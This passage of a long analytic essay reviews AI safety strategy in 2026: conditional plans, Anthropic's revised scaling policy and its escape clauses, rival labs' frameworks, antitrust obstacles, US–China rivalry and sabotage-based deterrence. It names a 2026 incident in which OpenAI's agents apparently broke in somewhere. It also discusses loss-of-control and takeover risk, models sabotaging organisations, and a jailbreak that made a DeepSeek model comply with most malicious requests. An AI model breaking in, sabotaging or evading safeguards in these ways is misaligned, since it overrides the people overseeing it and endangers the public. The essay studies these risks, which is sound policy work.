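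The events of 2026 partly support each side. Political will at the labs rose quickly, but much of that rise might have happened without any campaign, since the break-in by OpenAI's agents helped to change Amodei's mind. Advocates reply that an alarming incident leads to good policy only if officials already understand what it means and have a proposal ready. That is plausible, and it would make preparation important even if incidents change more minds than advocates do. But it is very hard to test, because we can't observe how the summer of 2026 would have gone without the advocates.

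Advocates can point out that, by one count in mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. That is still only about 7% of Congress, and discussing a danger is much easier for a politician than voting to slow down an industry. Campaigns can also backfire, which in the formula means moving probability in the wrong direction. An official who learns how powerful AI could become may decide that the country must build it first, and a hasty law may lock in the wrong rules for years.

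Greenblatt doesn't treat political will as entirely fixed either. In the Plan C roadmap, he and Larsen advise the leading company to use its AI systems to buy time by developing ways to verify international agreements and by demonstrating risks to governments. If this worked, a company that began with Plan C could help bring about Plan B or Plan A. The practical disagreement is then about when to start persuading governments and who should do it. Advocates want to start with officials now, while the roadmap leaves much of the job to a leading lab and AI systems more capable than today's.

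### Unlikely plans and crowded ones

The choice also depends on how much other people are already doing. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against racing to superintelligence, divided the AI safety community into people who want to win the race safely and people who don't want a race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply from October 2025, rejects that division as counterproductive. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make things go as well as possible if the race continues. The reply's main argument is that someone can consistently support both, and that Plan 2 has received so much more money that even a donor who thinks it is more likely to succeed might expect the next dollar to do more good in Plan 1.

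This is a sound point about diminishing returns. The first ten people to work on a neglected plan can take on its easiest tasks, but ten more people joining a crowded plan would probably find those tasks already taken. One commenter went further, saying effort should depend more on how neglected a plan is than on how likely it is. But a plan may be neglected because money can do little for it, and a donor who looked only at funding totals would miss that.

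The two plans can also interfere with each other, as another comment on the post suggests. Someone who has given up on stopping the race may want the lab they consider most careful to go faster, which makes the race harder to stop. Research that reassures politicians about Plan D might weaken the case for Plan A. The sum of *p* × *r* can represent these effects only if the adviser counts every change a piece of work causes, including changes to the probabilities of other plans.

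For some pessimists, how likely each plan is hardly affects the choice between them. A reader who responded to the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* thinks there is a 98% chance that continued research at the big labs will lead to extinction or a permanent loss of control. He therefore recommends preparing for unlikely futures in which political will suddenly appears. He calls this "playing to our outs", as a card player with a bad hand plays for the few cards that could still win. If nothing can lower the risk in Plans C and D, effort there is wasted however likely those plans are. Greenblatt's 45% leaves far more to gain. The disagreement is therefore about *r* as well as *p*, which may explain why Barnett and Scher concentrate on a halt despite the lack of support for one. *AI 2040* also allows for this view, since *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* lists a Plan S,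 for a full shutdown, among its alternatives.

Modest efforts may also reduce risk a great deal. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which collects experts' judgements over several rounds. It asked 272 experts to compare business as usual with a world in which organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce risks. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2030 at 9% in the second world, 8 percentage points lower than under business as usual. If they are right, the world could avoid nearly half of this risk without anything as ambitious as an international halt.

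The figures aren't comparable with Greenblatt's, because a catastrophe need not be a takeover and 2030 is an early cut-off. Because of the study's design, we also can't separate the experts' views on the value of precautions from their views on how severe each risk was to begin with. Even with pragmatic efforts, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Modest political will might therefore be well worth having and still leave the world in more danger than most people would accept.

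### Plans that branch when a condition fails

Greenblatt's plans vary with one condition, how much political will there is. A plan can also fail because a technical assumption is wrong, no matter who cooperates. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* examines the safety plan that Google published in April 2025 and lists eight conditions that must all hold, adding that there are many more. If those eight were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold would be only 43%.

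The alternative is to combine measures that depend on different conditions, so that if one measure's condition fails, another can still work. Google's plan does this in places. The company tries to train its models not to pursue harmful goals, and it also tries to limit the damage if that training fails, for example by restricting what a model can do. The author wants this breadth throughout a plan, including within each part, and considers Barnett and Scher's report the broadest published plan.

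If any one of three independent measures would be enough, and each has a 60% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 94%. But measures that look independent may share an unstated condition. Suppose all three require the developer to spend four months on safety before releasing a model, and there is a 50% chance that it will. The chance of success then falls to 47%. Adding a fourth measure that also needs four months would hardly help, but adding one that a small team could carry out in a week might help a lot. A planner who considers only technical conditions can therefore miss cooperation, the condition that Greenblatt's plans put first.

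People who prepare for every branch may prepare for none of them well, and the number of branches grows quickly. The breadth-first post recommends concentrating on the earliest branches, which cover the most probability.

Karnofsky later moved in a similar direction. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he prefers a playbook to a plan because a plan suggests that people will almost certainly fail unless several unlikely things go right. He thinks there is a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the effort to prevent one hardly grows. On that view, each useful measure improves the odds by itself. Barnett and Scher, who think building superintelligence soon would lead to loss of control by default, would expect much less from measures that don't together produce a halt.

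Anyone following a branching plan also has to notice which branch they are on. A lab's leaders may sincerely tell their safety team that it will have six months before the next big training run, then cut this to three weeks when a competitor releases a better model. The team would then have moved from Plan C to Plan D. It could protect itself by starting with the work that is most useful and takes the least effort, and by agreeing in advance on what would make it change course, such as a missed deadline for a safety test or a sudden cut in its computing budget.

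## Company safety policies when rivals may not follow

Frontier labs have also tried to decide in advance what would make them change their plans. Anthropic published the first safety policy of this kind in September 2023, and other companies soon adopted similar ones. The central idea is the if-then commitment, as Karnofsky (2024) puts it: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment if necessary.

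Suppose a lab's tests show that a new model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The lab may have promised not to release such a model until it has filters that block dangerous requests and security that stops thieves from copying it. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) presented such commitments as a way to prepare for dangers that models did not yet pose, without slowing the technology unnecessarily. Someone who thinks dangerous models are decades away can accept the same commitment as someone who expects them next year, because it places little burden on the lab until a model has the capability.

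In this simple form, the commitment depends only on what the company's own model can do. If every lab kept it, none would release a dangerous model without safeguards. A lab that was the only one to keep it might have to wait while less careful competitors overtook it.

### Escape clauses

Karnofsky foresaw this problem and suggested that early commitments include "escape clauses", which would let a company drop its commitments if a developer that wasn't following them came close to building more capable models. METR, which worked with him on the idea in 2023, proposed a more demanding version. A company would first have to exhaust other ways of dealing with the danger, including lobbying intensively for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own development was no longer safe.

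Under Karnofsky's short version, a lab could carry on quietly as soon as a careless rival got close. METR's version would require the lab to raise an alarm, which might persuade a government to restrain everyone.

Anthropic's own clause started out narrow and became broader. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces its history. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, it said, it would also press the US government to regulate. The 2024 condition is much more likely to be met than the remote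 emergency described in 2023, because rivals with weaker safeguards are normal in this industry.

### Anthropic's policy of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The company had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic removed this language, and with it the implication that the company would pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough.

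In the policy's introduction, Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is based on a forecast of what other developers will do, and it holds only if a lone pause makes things worse, as in the earlier example where the risk rose from 15% to 20%.

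The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its existing safeguards or improve on them | Make a strong case that neither users nor thieves will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
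| Help expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | Extend its existing safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | Make the same case for well-funded groups, probably with security close to a standard meant to stop theft by states |
| Sabotage the organisations that rely on them | Report publicly on the risk and on how it monitors its systems | Make a strong case that the systems will not carry out sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe |
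| Automate or dramatically speed up research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test its models for bad behaviour and accept some outside review | Make a strong case that no state, company insider or AI system will cause a catastrophe |

The two columns differ least in the first row, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. The largest difference is in the last row, which covers the systems that people worried about takeover risk fear most. For those systems, Anthropic says it can't guarantee safety on its own.

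In a post about the changes, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that when a model reached a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials were so slow that more powerful models were available before the results were. The federal government had also shifted its attention to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic doubted that one company could meet the highest standards alone, and cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

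Anthropic replaced the pause commitment mainly with disclosure. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals against which it publicly grades itself. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Even if Anthropic concludes that the industry's models pose a high risk, it may justify continuing, partly by citing what its rivals are doing. It must then publish what it knows about their safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve. This keeps part of METR's escape clause, but Anthropic only has to describe its lobbying, not show that it has exhausted the alternatives.

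Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which in version 3.0 meant roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
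- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

It also promises to try to match any better safeguard a rival has adopted, if it could do so with no greater burden, but it does not necessarily promise to delay while doing so.

Many people expect several labs to be close together and at least one to be careless. Neither promise to delay would hold in that situation, because the first lapses if any competitor is close and the second lapses if any competitor is careless.

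### Revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, which Anthropic (2026) described as a clarification. In the July version, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when its promises don't require a pause. This makes a pause sound more likely without committing the company to one.

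Other revisions changed who can check Anthropic's work. Since late April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers have needed the Trust's approval. In July, however, Anthropic stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular security clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, because it considers some information too sensitive to share more widely.

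Anthropic also rewrote the definition of "highly capable", on which its promises to delay depend. By July, a model qualified if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold was also met if Anthropic observed or expected AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. It was not met if AI tools were only maintaining a pace that would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Clarifying a vague definition is reasonable, but these promises don't bind the company very tightly if it can redefine the threshold while approaching it.

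Despite the new definition, Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had reached the threshold. It said it was relying on what it expected from future models.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He thinks this made it harder for anyone to trust the company in future, and harder for labs and governments to coordinate. He also gives Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep the promises. Another critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Others said people had made career decisions because of it.

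Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and led the rewrite, accepts that the company was responsible for this impression. But he says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He had hoped that the policies would push companies to build better safeguards, and that legislators would then turn those safeguards into law. The plan therefore depended on political will, which fell well short of his hopes. He has also said that critics have given few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

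The written record partly supports both sides. METR discussed escape clauses publicly in 2023, and Karnofsky did so in 2024. But Anthropic's original clause covered only extreme emergencies, so people had good reason to read the 2023 policy as a nearly unconditional promise. That reading became harder to defend after October 2024, at least for anyone who noticed the broader clause in a footnote. People who relied on conversations with employees may never have seen it.

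Karnofsky also argues that the old policy made it harder to assess risks honestly. If employees concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to pause, at great expense and, he thought, with little benefit to anyone, so they were under pressure to conclude that it hadn't. Anthropic's announcement in November is some evidence for this, because the company said it had reached its automated research threshold after reaching it no longer required a pause. But we don't know what it would have announced under the old policy.

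Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a real pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report that admits high risk but defends the release would get much less attention. Their opinion of the policy improved as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep.

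They still think Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They also think it should lobby harder for regulation if it believes that only collective action can solve the problem. They object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they warn that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

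According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one Roadmap goal in October, almost three months early. It built an automated system to look for ways around its weapons filters, and judged that the system did at least as well as the hundreds of people it rewards for finding them. This supports Karnofsky's view that companies work harder towards goals they can reach. But it is weak evidence about what Anthropic would sacrifice, because the company chose the goals partly for being achievable. In a second post on the policy, Mowshowitz calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. That seems right except for the promises to delay, though Anthropic can revise those too.

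### A statement and a delay in November

On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited its decision to drop its commitments to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not agree on what Anthropic should do.

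Amodei (2026) answers this kind of criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, though he may not have meant it as a reply. He writes that Anthropic tries to start a "Race to the Top", in which it shows that careful practices are possible and competition for staff and customers leads other companies to adopt them. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

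In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is then encouraging two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad bargain if even the best practices are inadequate. He also points out that a company can still set an example from second place, as Amodei admits. This weakens the case for staying in front, although Amodei thinks the example has less effect if the company isn't leading.

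Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports a delay of at least six weeks, which the company will extend if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

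Anthropic's policy does not seem to have required either step. The company said it had reached the relevant threshold, but Amodei said that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so it could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. There is also no sign that it had strong evidence that every rival had good safeguards. It therefore appears to have slowed down alone, in roughly the situation for which it had refused in February to promise anything.

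The six-week delay is consistent with the February argument, because it uses up only part of a lead of a few months. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But the delay shows that the disadvantage of pausing alone depends heavily on the length of the pause, which the February policy did not cover. Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. The delay counts against this prediction only if six weeks is significant and the policy contributed to it.

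Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem alarmed. But the company had been public for less than two weeks and the essay contained other news, so the rise is only weak evidence that restraint costs companies little. It is slightly better evidence that investors do not always punish restraint.

Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is hard to reconcile with the argument in the company's policy that a lone pause does harm by leaving the least careful developers in front. A lone pause would presumably still do that even then. Either Amodei thinks that stopping would then persuade others to stop, or he thinks that a company should not help build something it believes will be catastrophic, even if its absence makes no difference.

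### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow themselves

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also said it could lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

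Google DeepMind was much less specific in the *Frontier Safety Framework* it published in February 2025. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said they would protect society only if all relevant organisations adopted similar ones. It said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. It did not say what a rival would have to do to affect that decision, how Google DeepMind would confirm what the rival had done, or whether it would tell anyone.

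If a rival released a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own protections under stated conditions, and Google DeepMind could do so without meeting any conditions. Anthropic would have less to weaken because in 2026 it moved its most demanding safeguards into its recommendations for the industry. It promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, which is a firmer commitment than OpenAI or Google DeepMind made in 2025.

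OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets a low minimum. Suppose a careless lab's safeguards rate 2 out of 10 and OpenAI's rate 8. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still meet the requirement. If every other lab had the same rule, the least careful lab would determine roughly how careful they all had to be. The requirement not to increase the overall risk would then be the only real protection, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that requirement.

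### If every lab waits for the others

If each of these companies waits for its rivals, they may all end up with weak safeguards. Williams and Freund describe a change in Anthropic's policy that makes this more likely. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and would lower them only if its competitors' were weaker. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will add stronger ones only if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

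Suppose two labs can each choose strong or weak safeguards. If both follow the old rule, they start with strong safeguards, and if both follow the new rule, they start with weak ones. In either case, neither lab has a reason to change, so the starting point determines which safeguards they keep. The labs that start with weak safeguards need not be more selfish, since each would do more if the other did.

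If one lab follows the old rule and the other follows the new one, the result depends on who reacts first. The careful lab may lower its safeguards because the other lab's are weak, or the other lab may raise its own because the careful lab's are strong. A lab that wants strong safeguards at both should therefore keep its own in place long enough for others to respond, and tell them it is waiting.

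With more labs, a promise that depends on all of them is even less likely to take effect. If a lab has four competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of meeting the lab's conditions, the chance that all four do is only 41%. If the lab required at least three of the four, the chance would be 82%. It would have to accept some risk from the fourth, which might be tolerable if that competitor were far behind but not if it were in the lead.

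The labs' reasoning about rivals also works better for some dangers than for others. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model may add little to the risk, because criminals can use the first. But each lab that trains a powerful system creates a separate chance of losing control of it. If five labs each have an independent 4% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 18.5%. If one lab stops and nothing else changes, that falls to 15.1%. Each lab therefore adds a meaningful amount of risk, even though the other four are also dangerous. To claim that stopping wouldn't reduce the total, a lab would have to argue that its absence would make the others more dangerous, for instance because they would lose its safety research.

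A lab that expects its rivals to be careless should at least ask whether they would accept a deal, though none of this shows that labs should make unconditional promises.

### What a usable conditional commitment needs

A promise to act "if others do the same" leaves out most of what a rival would need to know before relying on it. Anthropic's promises have this weakness because they depend on "clear evidence", "strong evidence" and a "significant lead", which the company does not define. Anthropic also decides for itself whether these terms apply, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell. A competitor deciding whether to slow down can't predict from these promises whether Anthropic would slow down too.

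A lab might make a more usable promise by pledging not to begin a training run above a certain size before 1 June if three named competitors make the same promise by 1 March. It would also specify who checks compliance, what happens if one company withdraws, and what would allow training to resume. Naming the companies makes the condition easier to meet, but it leaves out anyone who catches up later. In September, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominated progress and that others would struggle to catch up. A promise between those two would be simple to arrange, but it would soon break down if he was wrong.

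Someone also has to verify that rival labs are keeping their promises. In his September essay, Amodei called embedding evaluators the key step, and Anthropic has since begun working with them. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that they are to have direct access to employees and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company may remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. If the same organisation had evaluators inside several labs, it could tell each lab whether the others had started a forbidden training run, without revealing how anyone's models work.

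Infobae objected that letting evaluators in is not the same as slowing down. Anthropic's November delay partly addresses this criticism. But evaluators can only confirm that a company is keeping a promise, so they add little to a conditional commitment until a company makes one precise enough to check.

The remaining obstacle is antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements to fix prices or limit output, and an agreement not to train better models for six months could look like a limit on output. A safety motive may not protect the labs, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would endanger public safety. Labs probably have more freedom to agree on technical safety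 standards, and the ban on agreements doesn't apply to a lab that decides independently to slow down.

A promise to stop if the others stop would help most, but it is also the promise that antitrust law makes most difficult. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could hold safety talks. Sam Altman said that safety work does not need to wait for a waiver. That is true of work a lab can do alone, but not obviously true of a joint slowdown.

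On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Public replies to a public essay seem weak evidence of an agreement, particularly when the leaders endorsed different things. But even a weak case costs money to defend, and lawyers might advise executives to say nothing about what they would do if a rival paused. That would make it harder for labs to learn whether a conditional commitment could work.

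In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal antitrust exemption for AI labs but welcomed guidance from regulators. They may be right to worry that labs would use a broad exemption to divide up the market or keep out new competitors. Guidance would reassure labs that the government won't sue them for a carefully defined safety agreement, but it would not stop private customers from suing, as the subscribers did in September. Congress would probably have to pass an exemption to prevent those lawsuits, but it could restrict the exemption to temporary training limits approved by an independent body.

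Without an exemption, a lab could reduce the legal risk by tying its promise to a public standard instead of a deal with its rivals. It might promise to delay any model that an independent evaluator judged unsafe, as long as the evaluator reported that no competitor had released a comparable model without meeting the same standard. Each company could adopt this policy separately, but it would also need to make the decision independently, because a court might still see an agreement if they all adopted the policy in the same week after talking to one another.

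## Advice to governments that expect rivalry to continue

A government can make it easier for labs to slow down together by holding every lab in the country to the same rules. Careful companies then don't lose customers to careless ones, and the labs don't need a private agreement that a court might strike down. But a government can't give orders to another government, so anyone advising Washington on how fast AI should advance has to predict what Beijing will do. Many advisers expect the two countries to keep competing whatever anyone recommends.

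Advisers who expect rivalry to continue give very different advice. Some want the United States to widen its lead, some would rely on each country's fear of sabotage, and others think the United States could safely slow down alone.

### Staying ahead of China

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an influential early case for the United States staying ahead of China. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and argued that the United States needed a healthy lead, partly because a country whose rival is only months behind has little time to make its systems safe.

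Anthropic's *2028* (2026), released in May, rests on two predictions. One is that the Chinese Communist Party, which already uses AI for censorship and surveillance, will use stronger systems to repress people with far fewer human enforcers, and will quickly put them to military use. The other is that Chinese labs, which have excellent researchers but too few advanced chips, can't keep up without American technology. Anthropic says they stay close to American labs by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad, and using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

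Anthropic advises the US government to close the gaps in export controls, punish distillation and help American companies sell AI around the world. It thinks this could secure a US lead over China of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In its other scenario, the US government does nothing, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Chinese companies win customers by charging less.

The safety part of the argument is that with a rival close behind, labs would rush their releases and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also doubts that Chinese labs would be careful if they were in the lead. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. When US government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

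The case for tighter controls would fail if Chinese labs kept pace after Washington closed the loopholes. They might do so using chips made in China. Anthropic sees little sign of this, and cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. However, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thought the controls had worked reasonably well but had also pushed China to invest more in a chip industry that would eventually make the controls useless.

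A large lead could also be dangerous in itself. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Anthropic expects such an advantage to deter aggression, but a government that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to act before that happens.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

That danger is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They predict that no great power will let another build superintelligence without interference. Rivals have a reason to stop the project either way, because the builder would endanger every country if it lost control of the system and could dominate the rest if it kept control. They also have fairly easy ways to stop it,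 from cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres.

They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that helped to prevent nuclear war, and they think it already exists. They advise states not to bid for dominance, because that would invite an attack. To keep the standoff stable, they say each state should make clear how it would respond to particular actions, build its data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. They also want states to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and to make more of their own.

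Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND soon objected that the nuclear comparison was weak. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, so its threat works even if the attack is a surprise, but sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds. Suppose a state has an 80% chance of noticing a rival's project in time and a 70% chance of then disabling it. It would stop the project only 56% of the time, and a rival that expected superintelligence to make it permanently secure might accept those odds.

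Noticing a project in time may be hard. Koonin (2026) writes in *Regulating AI Development* that outsiders can't distinguish a training run from a weather forecast. He exaggerates the problem at the frontier, where data centres are large enough to appear in satellite images, but those images can't show what the chips are computing. There may also be no obvious moment to strike, because AI research advances in many small steps. A state that waits for certainty may act too late, but if it attacks too early, it starts a conflict over an ordinary data centre. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of war as high in their version of this scenario.

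Spying could solve part of the detection problem. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it's entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. If so, it knows more about their progress than the critics assume, but it has less reason to sabotage a project it can copy.

The advice against bidding for dominance depends partly on the threat of sabotage being real. If a major project stayed hidden until it succeeded, or recovered from an attack within days, fear of sabotage would no longer be a reason for restraint. Katzke and Futerman's other reasons, such as the risk of losing control, would remain.

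### Governing at home because treaties are unlikely

In 2025, Dean Ball considered several ways to govern frontier AI and concluded that there was "currently no path" to a global system. The United States and China were in a long struggle over many issues, including technical standards, and international institutions were weakening. Ball did not oppose diplomacy, but he thought American effort would achieve more at home.

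Under his plan, a government commission would license private organisations to set safety and security standards. Developers could choose whether to join one, and each organisation would audit its members every year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. A developer that acted recklessly or deceitfully would lose this protection, and the commission could shut down a negligent organisation by withdrawing its licence.

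The forecast of rivalry also explains why Ball offered protection from lawsuits. He argued that every month matters in competition with China and that a single bad court ruling could set the American industry back by much more than a month. He expected the competing regulators to find better and cheaper methods. They might also compete to be lenient, and the plan relies on the commission to prevent that. A lab that isn't worried about lawsuits would gain little from the bargain.

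Ball's advice would change if Washington and Beijing began to negotiate enforceable limits. He allowed for this possibility, and thought that a country with a working domestic system would be better prepared to use a brief diplomatic opening. His idea of licensed private assessors has since become more popular. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Frontier Act, as introduced in July, would have the government license such assessors. But it would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", which is much more coercive than Ball's voluntary scheme.

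Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, is more pessimistic about restraint, including at home. Koonin makes three predictions:

- Inspectors will not be able to verify limits on AI development, because it leaves no equivalent of an enrichment plant to visit.
- States will sign agreements and then defect when compliance becomes expensive, as he thinks they have done on climate change.
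- Voters will not support restraint for long, because AI also brings better medicine, farming and education.

Koonin therefore recommends measures that would help even if nobody slowed down. Labs would keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to examine in confidence. Governments would protect critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks and fund research into how models work. They would seek international agreements only on a few narrow subjects, such as AI that designs biological weapons. He also wants the United States to stay at the frontier, and calls it "strategic abdication" to slow Western labs without slowing others equally.

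Koonin's case against verification seems too broad. He says that dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions are doing frontier development, and that a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account. That is true of small models. But according to Anthropic's May paper, China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded labs trying to build frontier models. Inspectors would have a much smaller task if they had to watch only the largest data centres in those two countries. A reliable way to do this would undermine Koonin's objection to broader limits, although both governments would still have to want the limits.

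### Slowing down without China

Some people accept that a treaty is unlikely and conclude that America may not need one. In *America First*, the blogger mtslive points out that American labs often say they can't slow down because China would overtake them, but also that Chinese labs advance largely by copying American models. If the second claim is true, an American slowdown might slow China too.

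mtslive calls this speculation and suggests a measurement that would test it: how much of each new foreign model's capability comes from public American models. If the share was large, Washington could act alone and much faster than diplomats could negotiate. If it was small, a lone slowdown would give away the lead.

In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examined two ways to slow US AI. The government could restrict what labs use to make progress, such as computing power or AI systems that do research. Alternatively, labs could keep building models but wait longer before releasing them. Suppose Chinese labs gain six months of progress by following American labs. If American labs held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have only older models to learn from, and the real gap between them might barely change.

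Releasing models later would give the public some protection from hackers and terrorists who misuse new models. It would do much less about takeover risk, because a lab can lose control of a model it has never released. ChinaTalk accepts that delaying releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. An adviser mainly worried about misaligned AI would have to recommend the restrictions on research or computing power, which use up more of the lead.

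### Amodei's proposals of June and November

Dario Amodei wants the United States both to stay ahead and to slow down. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass tests before they carry passengers. He proposed mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a model that failed. He thought stricter rules might become necessary, but did not want to adopt them before the evidence supported them.

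By November he was asking for more. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the five parts of his proposed law, which would apply only to frontier companies:

1. A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
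3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's.
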